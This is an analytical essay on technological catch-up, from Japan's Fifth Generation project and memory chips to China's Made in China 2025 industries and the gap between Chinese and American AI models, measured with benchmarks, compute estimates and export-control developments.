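The project's main problem was that nobody knew how to write down enough knowledge for a computer to understand ordinary language, and faster hardware alone would not have solved it. Modern language models learn from huge amounts of text instead. They run on highly parallel hardware, and Fuchi's team was right that parallel computing would matter, though it expected the processors to do a different kind of work.

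Unlike the chipmakers, ICOT had no leading product to copy or improve on. DRAM makers knew years in advance that customers would want four times as much memory at a lower price, while ICOT had to guess in 1982 what kind of computer people would want in 1992.

### Alarm in America and Britain

Japan's success in memory chips made the Fifth Generation plan look credible abroad. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could dominate computing and called for a national response.

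A group of American computer and chip companies founded a joint research company, MCC, in 1982. In 1983 the US military's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its goals included a self-driving vehicle and a computer assistant for fighter pilots. Britain launched the Alvey Programme the same year, with a budget of £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million.

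The DARPA and Alvey programmes together cost more than three times as much as the Japanese project that had helped prompt them. They supported much useful research, but DARPA's programme, like the Japanese project, did not achieve the machine intelligence it had aimed for. Alvey did not rescue Britain's computer industry, and in 1990 Fujitsu bought most of ICL, the country's largest computer maker.

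Policymakers had reason to worry about Japanese competition, which was already taking the DRAM market from American firms and soon drove most of them out. But they wrongly assumed that a government that had helped its firms catch up with a known product could also choose the next important technology.

### Catch-up cycles and windows of opportunity

Economists have looked for a pattern in such changes of leadership. Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, describe a cycle in which a newcomer enters an industry, gradually catches up, moves ahead and eventually falls behind another newcomer. They judge leadership mainly by share of the world market. Low wages can help a newcomer enter, but overtaking the leader usually requires a "window of opportunity", which can open in three ways:

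- **Technology:** a new technology makes the leader's skills or equipment less valuable.
- **Demand:** new customers appear, or a downturn makes it cheaper to enter the industry.
- **Policy:** governments change the rules, subsidise research or protect local firms.

A window of opportunity helps only newcomers that already have the skills and money to use it. Leaders can respond and stay ahead, but they often keep investing in the technology that made them successful. Lee and Malerba summarise studies of six industries.

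| Industry | Changes of leader | Important windows |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Motorola to Nokia (1998), then to Samsung (2012) | Digital networks, then smartphones |
| Memory chips | US to Japan (1982), then to South Korea (1993) | New chip generations, downturns, the 1986 agreement |
| Cameras | Germany to Japan (mid-1960s) | Single-lens reflex cameras |
| Regional jets | Europe to Canada (1995), then to Brazil (2005) | Changes in the size of aircraft that airlines wanted |
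| Steel | US to Japan (1980), then to South Korea (1998) | A new type of furnace, then cheap equipment in a downturn |
| Wine | New producers such as Australia gained on France and Italy (1990s), which later recovered | New consumers, then changing tastes and European reforms |

Memory chips fit this framework, but mostly in hindsight. Japan and South Korea each took the lead as the industry moved to a new generation of chips. However, the lead changed countries only twice across the eight generations between 1970 and 1991, and it has not changed countries in the many generations since. A new generation gave followers a chance to take the lead, but it was a poor predictor of whether they would.

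Shin suggests that the technology window narrowed in the 1990s. Early DRAMs had to meet about ten technical standards, while a later type had to meet about 330, which favoured established firms that helped to write them. Samsung could also use its older DRAM factories to make flash memory, which phones use for storage, and so spread the factories' cost over more products. These are plausible reasons for Samsung's long lead, but Shin identified them after the lead had lasted twenty years.

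The government policies that gave latecomers an opening would have been even harder to predict. Japan had the VLSI consortium, but South Korea benefited from an agreement that the United States and Japan made for their own reasons. A forecaster in 1985 would have had to foresee both the agreement and Samsung's willingness to keep investing through years of losses.

Lee and Malerba's study concentrates on industries where leadership changed, so it can't be used to estimate how often followers overtake leaders, though it does offer mechanisms to look for. They also describe "aborted" catch-up, in which a follower gains ground and then stalls, and cite the Irish software industry as an example, but they don't count such cases.

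Shin's comparison of different types of chips is a little more informative. Leadership changed twice in memory chips but not at all in microprocessors or specialised chips, where design matters more. Shin concludes that successful catch-up was "more an exception than a rule" in the industry's history of more than fifty years. This comparison still leaves out most of the failed attempts. German and Taiwanese companies also invested heavily in DRAM but never took the lead, and the largest German producer, Qimonda, went bankrupt in 2009. Calculating a base rate would require a list of all such attempts, like those researchers have compiled for nuclear weapons programmes.

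## Chinese industries that reached the frontier and industries that have not

China has a nearly complete list of its attempts to catch up, including the failed ones. In 2015 its government launched Made in China 2025, a plan to lead the world in ten groups of industries, and government advisers published targets for each group before anyone knew the results. These industries also shared a political system, a state-dominated banking sector and a supply of engineers, so differences between countries can't explain why only some reached the frontier.

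### How many targets China met

The advisers' document, known as the Green Book, contains more than 250 targets. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025) assessed 40 of them for a commission that advises the US Congress. The targets cover Chinese firms' share of the world market, the share of products and parts from domestic suppliers, and the development of particular technologies by a given date.

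| Industry | Met | Mixed | Missed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Electric and fuel-efficient vehicles | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medicines and medical devices | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Electrical equipment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ships | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Robots | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rail | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Farm machinery | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Machine tools | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chips | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
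| Aviation | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| New materials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **14** | **5** | **19** | **2** |

China met 14 of the 38 targets that Blaugher and colleagues could judge, or 37%. Without aviation, which accounts for seven of the 19 misses, the rate is 45%. They conclude, more favorably, that China broadly succeeded in half of the sectors. They count ships as a success based on one target met and two mixed results, and they separate space from aviation, although the plan had combined them.

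Other counts are much higher. According to Blaugher and colleagues, the South China Morning Post's *Made in China 2025* covered more than 260 goals in 2024 and found that China had met 86% of them. An academic quoted in CKGSB's *Made in China 2025* put the share at 60% to 70%. The newspaper names some of the missed goals but gives no rule for deciding when a goal was met. Many of the successes it counts are products that Chinese firms can now make, such as servers and desktop processors. Blaugher and colleagues give more weight to market share, which is a harder test.

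Meeting a target is also different from reaching the frontier. China met its target of having one or two of the world's top five robot makers because a Chinese company bought Kuka, a leading German one. It missed its target of selling 40% of its trains abroad partly because it was building so many railways at home. The chip "targets" for 2020 were projections that analysts had already criticised as unrealistic. China's shipbuilders were on course to dominate their industry before the plan began.

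Some of the data are also doubtful. Blaugher and colleagues calculate that Chinese brands had about 91% of China's electric car market in 2024, well above the 80% target. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* gives 52% for 2023, well below the target. Such a large jump in one year is implausible, and the lower figure may cover all cars, not just electric ones.

Rhodium Group, which looked at broader outcomes instead of counting targets, found that China had done best at replacing imports, partly by getting foreign companies to manufacture there. Chinese firms had made less progress in replacing those foreign companies, and in most of the plan's sectors they still trailed in revenue and technology. The South China Morning Post reports on a Chinese Academy of Engineering index that scores each country's manufacturing sector as a whole on output, efficiency and innovation. China's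 score rose from 57% of the US score in 2012 to 68% in 2022.

### Five industries that caught up

The table gives approximate starting dates, since few of these industries began with a single decision.

| Industry | Start | Early position | Recent position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | About 2001 | Almost no world output | At least 80% of every stage of production |
| Batteries | 1990s | Japanese, then also South Korean, firms led | A Chinese firm, CATL, has been the largest maker of car batteries since 2017 |
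| Electric cars | 2007 | BYD, now the largest maker, still sold only 69,000 in 2015 | BYD sold 4.3 million in 2024, including hybrids |
| High-speed rail | 2004 | Foreign designs, and 670 km of track in 2008 | Over 50,000 km by the end of 2025, more than the rest of the world combined |
| Telecom equipment | 1987 | Huawei resold imported telephone switches | Huawei had about 30% of the world market in 2025 |

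These industries are also at or near the technical frontier, which market share alone doesn't prove, because a cheap product can sell widely without being the best. In 2025 the Chinese company LONGi set a record for two-layer solar cells with one that converts nearly 35% of sunlight into electricity. Chinese trains run at 350 km/h on 17 lines, while the fastest services in Japan and France run at 320 km/h. Ford has licensed battery technology from CATL. In 2025 BYD also passed Tesla in sales of purely electric cars, with about 2.3 million to 1.6 million.

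High-speed rail is the clearest example of how China acquired foreign technology. Between 2004 and 2006 the government invited Kawasaki, Bombardier, Alstom and Siemens to bid for contracts, on condition that they worked with Chinese manufacturers and transferred their technology. By 2009 Chinese manufacturers had about 85% of the domestic market. The foreign companies knew they might be training a competitor, but they accepted the terms because China was likely to be the largest customer they would ever have.

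The electric car industry depended more on protecting and subsidising the home market. From 2015 to 2019, buyers got subsidies only for cars with Chinese-made batteries. Cities bought electric buses and taxis, and drivers could register an electric car faster than a petrol one. These policies were expensive and led to so much overcapacity that most Chinese electric car and battery companies were losing money in 2025.

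### Airliners, jet engines, advanced chips and lithography

The state-owned company COMAC was founded in 2008 to build large airliners. Its C919 competes with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. COMAC promised the first delivery for 2019 but made it in December 2022. It had delivered 43 C919s by the end of September 2026, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026). Airbus delivers about 50 A320-family jets in an average month.

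COMAC's C919 works well enough for daily service, averaging 3.2 flights a day per aircraft, compared with 3.7 for the A320. It has a shorter range and burns more fuel than its rivals, but COMAC's main difficulty is building more C919s. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports that COMAC's deliveries of all aircraft fell by 35% this year, as trade tensions with the United States restricted its access to Western engines and avionics.

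China has been developing the CJ-1000A, its own engine for the C919 airliner, since about 2009 and planned to have it on the market by 2025. In November 2025 the engine was still in trials and had not flown on a C919. The Western engine that the C919 uses has powered other airliners since 2016, so China is at least ten years behind.

SMIC, founded in 2000, is China's best manufacturer of advanced logic chips, including those that train AI models. One way to measure its lag is to compare when SMIC and Taiwan's TSMC, the world leader, began mass-producing each generation of chips.

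| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 14 to 16 nanometres | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |

In late 2025, SMIC's best process still fell short of the 5-nanometre process TSMC introduced in 2020. Blaugher and colleagues report that many analysts put China "at least two years" behind, but these dates suggest a gap of five years or more. SMIC has improved greatly since 2015, but it has not narrowed the gap with TSMC.

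China has done better in other kinds of chips. Its share of the world's capacity for older logic chips rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. Chinese companies made almost no memory chips in 2015, but met 10% to 15% of the country's demand for them by 2022.

SMIC's biggest handicap is in lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never shipped one to China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to print finer patterns, which costs more and spoils more chips.

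*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began limited production of its own immersion DUV machines, the best of the older type of lithography machine, in July 2026. ASML began producing them about twenty years earlier. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives a production target of five a year, compared with about 130 at ASML. Chinese companies are much stronger in machines that etch silicon or deposit thin films on it.

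China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it had not made any chips by August 2026. In October a Shanghai company showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production. ASML's sources were about as weak in 2012, and the company took roughly five years to reach the 250 watts that chipmakers needed. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reaches a similar judgement about how far China still has to go.

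### Does complexity make technology hard to copy?

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that weapons have become so complex that rising powers can no longer copy them easily, even with stolen designs. In their account, much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. It is also spread among thousands of engineers and workers, so a country could not acquire it by hiring or kidnapping a few of them.

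Stolen blueprints may be out of date or leave out how to make a material or fit the parts together. In an interview, Mauro Gilli gives examples of tiny errors that can destroy an aircraft, such as impurities in a turbine blade or slightly loose fasteners (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*). Even a perfect part can corrode because of the metal next to it.

A simple formula shows why small errors matter more in complex products. If a machine has n essential parts and each fails independently with probability q, the chance that they all work is

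(1 − q)^n.

If a machine needs all of its 100,000 parts to work, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the machine works about 90% of the time. If each part is ten times as likely to fail, it works only about 37% of the time. Real machines have backup systems and parts that don't matter much, but a follower still has to get a large number of things right at once.

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to copy a rival's best weapon. Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a new type of battleship, in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship within about three years. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, and they doubted that it matched the F-22. They argue that if copying works, it should work for China, which had the help of foreign investment, trade and large-scale cyberespionage.

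The opposing view is that latecomers benefit from copying. A China-US Focus article argues that by imitating American weapons, China can spend less and build new hardware faster and in larger numbers than the United States, and might eventually surpass it. It acknowledges that China was still decades behind in some areas, such as submarines, and that a latecomer can waste its opportunity.

The Chinese cases give some support to each side. Jet engines fit the complexity argument best. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and, according to Mauro Gilli, had spent more than $20 billion on engines in the ten years before 2019. Its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. The example is weaker now that China fits its own engines to the J-20, because complexity delayed Chinese military engines by decades but did not prevent them. Airlines are harder to satisfy because they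 need engines that burn little fuel and run for thousands of hours between overhauls.

High-speed trains are complex too, but China mastered them within a few years because foreign engineers taught Chinese engineers. This supports Gilli and Gilli's argument about tacit knowledge, but it also suggests that complexity matters much less when the people who have that knowledge are willing to share it.

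Learning from foreign firms doesn't always work, however. Chinese carmakers gained more from the switch to electric cars than from copying foreign petrol technology. They began forming joint ventures with foreign carmakers in the 1980s, but foreign brands still had about 60% of China's petrol car market in 2024. Chinese firms overtook them in electric cars, where decades of experience with engines and gearboxes mattered little.

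The space programme is the hardest case for Gilli and Gilli's argument. American law bars NASA scientists from working with Chinese ones, and Chinese rockets and satellites can't use American parts. China still landed a rover on Mars in 2021 and finished a space station in 2022, two years late. But these projects had fixed goals and a single customer, and a space agency doesn't have to make thousands of copies at a competitive price.

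### What separates the two groups

Companies can improve each part of a modular product separately because the parts fit together in standard ways, while changing one part of an integrated product often means redesigning others. The table compares the industries on modularity and four other features, based on rough judgements.

| Feature | Solar, batteries, electric cars | High-speed rail | Telecom equipment | Airliners and jet engines | Advanced chips and EUV |
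|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly modular | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Large home market | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign firms withheld key technology during catch-up | No | No | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign certification a major barrier | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Time between generations | 1–5 years | About 10 years | About 10 years | 15 years or more | 2–3 years |

Modularity helps an industry reach the frontier, but high-speed rail shows that it isn't essential. The size of the home market doesn't distinguish the industries that got there from those that haven't. China bought more than 30% of the world's chips in 2022, and its airlines are among the largest buyers of aircraft, yet both industries still lag. It matters more whether domestic customers will buy a product before it is as good as the foreign one. State-owned airlines will, but China's electronics exporters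 needed the best chips available, so the government was reluctant to keep foreign chips out.

Fast and slow product cycles can also each help or hinder a follower. New generations of mobile networks gave Huawei several chances to catch up, while new generations of chips keep raising the standard SMIC has to reach. Airliners change slowly, which should help COMAC catch up but also gives it little practice. A battery maker can test a small improvement on the production line within weeks. Blaugher and colleagues similarly find that China did best where companies could innovate on the factory floor and worse where progress depended on basic research.

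Certification has delayed the C919's sales abroad. European regulators began assessing the aircraft in 2021 and have said they can't certify it before 2028. Certification can't explain the slow deliveries to Chinese airlines, because Chinese regulators have already approved the aircraft. Medicines also need foreign approval, and American regulators have approved seven Chinese-developed ones since 2019, enough to meet the plan's target.

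Of the five features, only whether foreign firms withheld key technology matches the outcome in every column. In a 2020 study that Rhodium Group cites, American companies made up almost three-fifths of the C919's main suppliers and European companies another third. Half of the 14 Chinese suppliers were joint ventures with foreign firms. The C919's engines need an American export licence, so Washington can slow production. In chips, the Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, and the United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022.

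But government restrictions did not create these gaps. SMIC was already four years behind TSMC in 2015, and the C919 was years late before Washington restricted its parts. Companies had also kept their best technology out of China for commercial reasons, and could do so because few others had it. Rhodium Group found that Chinese firms gained most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large domestic market or had no established leader. Advanced chips need a lot of capital and have a large domestic market, but they also have established leaders.

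Restrictions can also help Chinese suppliers by giving them customers. Chinese cotton-picking machines took over the domestic market after American sanctions over forced labour in Xinjiang cut farms off from foreign brands. SMIC would have had little reason to try a Chinese lithography machine if it could have bought whatever it wanted from ASML. So export controls may lengthen China's lag for years while making it more likely that China eventually develops its own machines.

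### Stalls and unfinished catch-up

The C919 and Chinese lithography machines have not stalled, since both have recently moved from prototypes to production. SMIC comes closer to a stall, because its lag behind TSMC has not shrunk in ten years. China is still trying in all these industries. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Made in China 2025* (2026) notes that China continues to pursue advanced chips and aircraft engines, and its plan for 2026 to 2030 puts even more emphasis on advanced manufacturing.

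Early judgements can be badly wrong. Airbus, founded in 1970, delivered only 61 aircraft in 1988, when it was as old as COMAC is now. Someone counting successes that year could easily have listed it as an expensive failure. It passed Boeing in annual deliveries for the first time in 2003. ASML produced its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and it took about 13 years for chips made with EUV to appear in products that people could buy. Neither example shows that China will succeed, and COMAC is well behind Airbus's pace, but 18 years is too short a time to conclude that a new aircraft maker has failed.

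Counting unfinished cases as failures biases a success rate downward, and leaving them out biases it upward. Five of the nine industries in this comparison have reached the frontier, so the success rate is 56% if the other four count as failures and 100% if they are left out. Neither figure is a base rate, because these nine were picked for their contrasting results. Deadlines cause a similar problem in the Made in China 2025 scorecard. Two of the 19 missed targets, for the space station and the first C919 delivery, were only late. Counting them as successes raises the share of targets met from 37% to 42%.

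A better method is to calculate, for each year after a programme starts, what share of the programmes still under way reached the frontier that year. Programmes that haven't ended yet count for the years they have lasted so far, so nobody has to guess how they will end. Applying this to the Green Book would require a date for each success, which the published scorecards mostly don't give.

The industries that catch up first are usually the easier ones. China took about five years to master high-speed trains with foreign help, and Huawei took about 25 years to become the largest maker of telecom equipment. Predictions of when China will have a competitive jet engine or EUV machine would probably be too early if they were based only on those times.

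## The AI frontier since 2023: countries and companies

China's best maker of advanced chips is about five years behind Taiwan's, but Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones. American companies have built every record-setting model since 2023, and Chinese companies have usually matched each record about half a year later. The lead has passed from one American company to another nine times over that period.

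### The gap on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The table compares the best models each country had released by a given date, using Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026.

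| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | GPT-4 (126) | InternLM-7B (102) | 24 |
| 7 May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (128) | DeepSeek-V2 (125) | 3 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 (143) | Qwen2.5-72B (129) | 14 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1 (143) | DeepSeek-R1 (140) | 3 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146) | 7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (162) | Kimi K2.6 (151) | 11 |
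| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162) | Kimi K3 (157) | 5 |

The gap changes sharply whenever either side releases a strong model, so a forecaster can find almost any trend by choosing the dates. It shrank from 14 points to 3 in the five weeks before DeepSeek released R1, then grew to 11 over the next 15 months.

A steadier measure is how long each American record lasted before a Chinese model matched it. GPT-4's record lasted 18 months. Between February 2024 and February 2026, American companies set 14 more records, and Chinese models matched all of them within four to nine months. The average was about six months for records set in 2024 and about seven for those set later. No Chinese model had matched the three newest records by mid-August 2026, when the data end.

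China's lag shrank a great deal up to 2024 but has not shrunk since. This is an unusual stall, because the frontier sped up. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch finds that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Chinese developers had to improve more than twice as fast as before to stay six or seven months behind.

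At 14 points a year, the 5-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 equals a little over four months of progress. Epoch's margins of error are wide, at about 3 points either way for each model, so the true gap could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. Revisions to the index can also change the gap, which for November 2025 was 9 points in an earlier version and is now 7.

Converting points into months adds further uncertainty, because the result depends heavily on which earlier model counts as a match. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. But 8 points is nearly seven months at the usual rate of progress, and Epoch compares the 8-point gap with the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more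 than eight months apart.

### Two months or eight

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that the chance of model i solving task j is

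p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then compares each Chinese model with the trend among leading American ones. It gives equal weight to five subjects: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The size of the gap varies greatly between subjects.

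| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of three tests) | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Science (average of two tests) | 82% | 82% | 88% |
| Software: fixing known bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software: translating programs (unpublished test) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning (mostly unpublished test) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% |

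DeepSeek V4 Pro did at least as well on mathematics and science tests as a leading American model released less than three months earlier. These tests are nearly too easy for the best models, so they can't reveal a large difference. DeepSeek did much worse on long practical tasks and on tests whose questions its developers could not have seen.

CAISI's eight-month figure warrants caution. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had some of its weakest results, make up two-fifths of the weight, but each is measured by a single test. CAISI estimated the cybersecurity score from only some of the tasks. Outsiders cannot check the software test, which is unpublished, and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is doubtful for a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking.

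But CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. Epoch's index also supports CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 149, just below the 150 that GPT-5 had scored eight and a half months earlier. Two other Chinese models released that month, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, scored 151. Kimi K2.6 was only about five months behind the first American model to score higher. CAISI and Epoch disagree more about whether DeepSeek V4 Pro was China's best model than about how good it was.

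CAISI had found a similar pattern in an earlier model from Moonshot. In November 2025, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far. The model beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one mathematics test, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

### Gaps in percentages

By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on a chat leaderboard, and called the gap effectively closed.

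On such a leaderboard, people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating, and the chance that people prefer the higher-rated model is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference in ratings. The best models had ratings of around 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points. People would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, which is indeed a small advantage. But the percentage itself means very little. Adding 1,500 points to every rating would halve it without changing a single vote.

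CAISI's scores use almost the same scale but show a much larger gap, with GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time. The two results are compatible because two models can write equally pleasant answers to everyday questions even if only one of them can finish a long programming job.

Financial analysts and newspapers also often express the gap as a percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3% by October, the lowest on record.

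The ECI did not show the same improvement in June. Bloomberg Intelligence attributed much of that improvement to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that topped a ranking for programming tasks. On the ECI, which is broader, GLM-5.2 scored below a Chinese model released a month earlier, so it did not narrow the gap.

Percentages of ECI scores would also make almost any gap look small. Kimi K3's score is 3% below Claude Fable 5's, but the score of GPT-4, which was more than three years old by then, is only 22% below. Time lags are easier to interpret, despite their uncertainty. All these measures compare released models, so they don't capture any lead a company may have with an unreleased model.

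### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, making it by far the largest open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It ranked third among all models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

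By mid-August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 also had a slightly higher ECI score than any model from Google, Meta or xAI, although the differences were well within the margin of error. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly ahead. For a time, the gap between the United States and China was a gap between two American companies and Moonshot.

Kimi K3 did considerably worse on hacking tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks, and with the best American models.

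| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 to 7 |
| Flaws in a web browser's code that the model used to take full control, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 |

This assessment was preliminary and used only a few tests. The two institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from only one benchmark. They also turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would find those models less willing to help. Even so, the gaps are large and consistent with CAISI's earlier evaluations, in which Chinese models did worst on long practical tasks.

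No ECI scores are available for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which were released after the ECI data end. If the American frontier has kept to its trend, it reached about 169 in early December 2026. Kimi K3 would then be 11 to 12 points, or about ten months, behind, though a newer Chinese model may have done better.

More recent rankings are incomplete. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. Meta ranked third among companies, ahead of every Chinese developer. Artificial Analysis had also increased its use of unpublished questions, which are harder for companies to prepare for. On a test of tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Kimi K3 scored 12.2%, the same as xAI's Grok 4.7, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 scored 9.4%. These results suggest that the best Chinese models are still competitive with second-tier American ones, but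 they don't show how far the leaders have moved ahead.

### Computing power and efficiency

American developers have far more computing power than Chinese developers, about ten times as much by some projections, because export controls keep the best chips out of China and Chinese factories can't yet make equally good ones in large numbers. If computing power alone decided who led, Chinese models would probably be much further behind.

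Epoch AI estimates how much computation developers used to train some models. The estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training computation (10²⁴ operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4 | 140 |
| Grok 3 (US) | April 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
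| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 15 | 144 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

A developer that uses more computation than another does not reliably produce the better model. DeepSeek-R1 slightly outscored Grok 3 with about one-ninetieth of the computation, and GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about one-eighth.

Followers benefit because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of e each year, a follower with 1/R of the leader's computation matches the leader's model after

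ln(R) / ln(e) years.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh as much computation as GPT-5. If efficiency triples each year, Moonshot should have needed more than two years to match GPT-5 with that much computation, but it came within 2 points in under six months. Even if the estimate of GPT-5's computation is several times too high, ordinary progress in efficiency would not explain such a short lag.

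Several other things could explain this. Chinese researchers may be unusually good at saving computation because they have had to be. Leaders also reveal which approaches work, as the Americans did in 1945 when they showed that an atomic bomb was possible. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models were worth building, DeepSeek had one within about four months. Some Chinese models may also do better on benchmarks than in real use, as CAISI's unpublished tests suggest.

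Comparing single training runs also understates the American advantage. Companies use a lot of computing power on experiments before the final run and on serving customers afterwards. A company with ten times as many chips can test more ideas, even if it doesn't use ten times as much computation for each model. This would help explain why American companies keep setting records even though Chinese companies match them cheaply.

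### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a more contentious explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models without permission. The Chinese companies deny it. DeepSeek's researchers said in 2025 that they had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages they used to train the underlying model contained some AI-written text.

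Distillation would explain why followers have caught up quickly with little computation but haven't taken the lead. It might also explain why their models do well on familiar questions and worse on new ones. But published research and training aimed at well-known benchmarks would have the same effects, so the test results can't show how much each contributed.

Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have published original methods for training models more cheaply, which American companies can also study and use. Distillation has probably shortened the Chinese lag by an unknown amount, while limited computing power has probably helped stop Chinese companies from taking the lead.

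Kimi K3 is some evidence that computing power matters. It was much larger than earlier Chinese models, and it brought Chinese models closer to the frontier than they had been for months. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3's development.

### The American rule of November 2026

Export controls had stopped Chinese companies from importing the best American chips, but not from renting time on those chips in other countries. On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that it says is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

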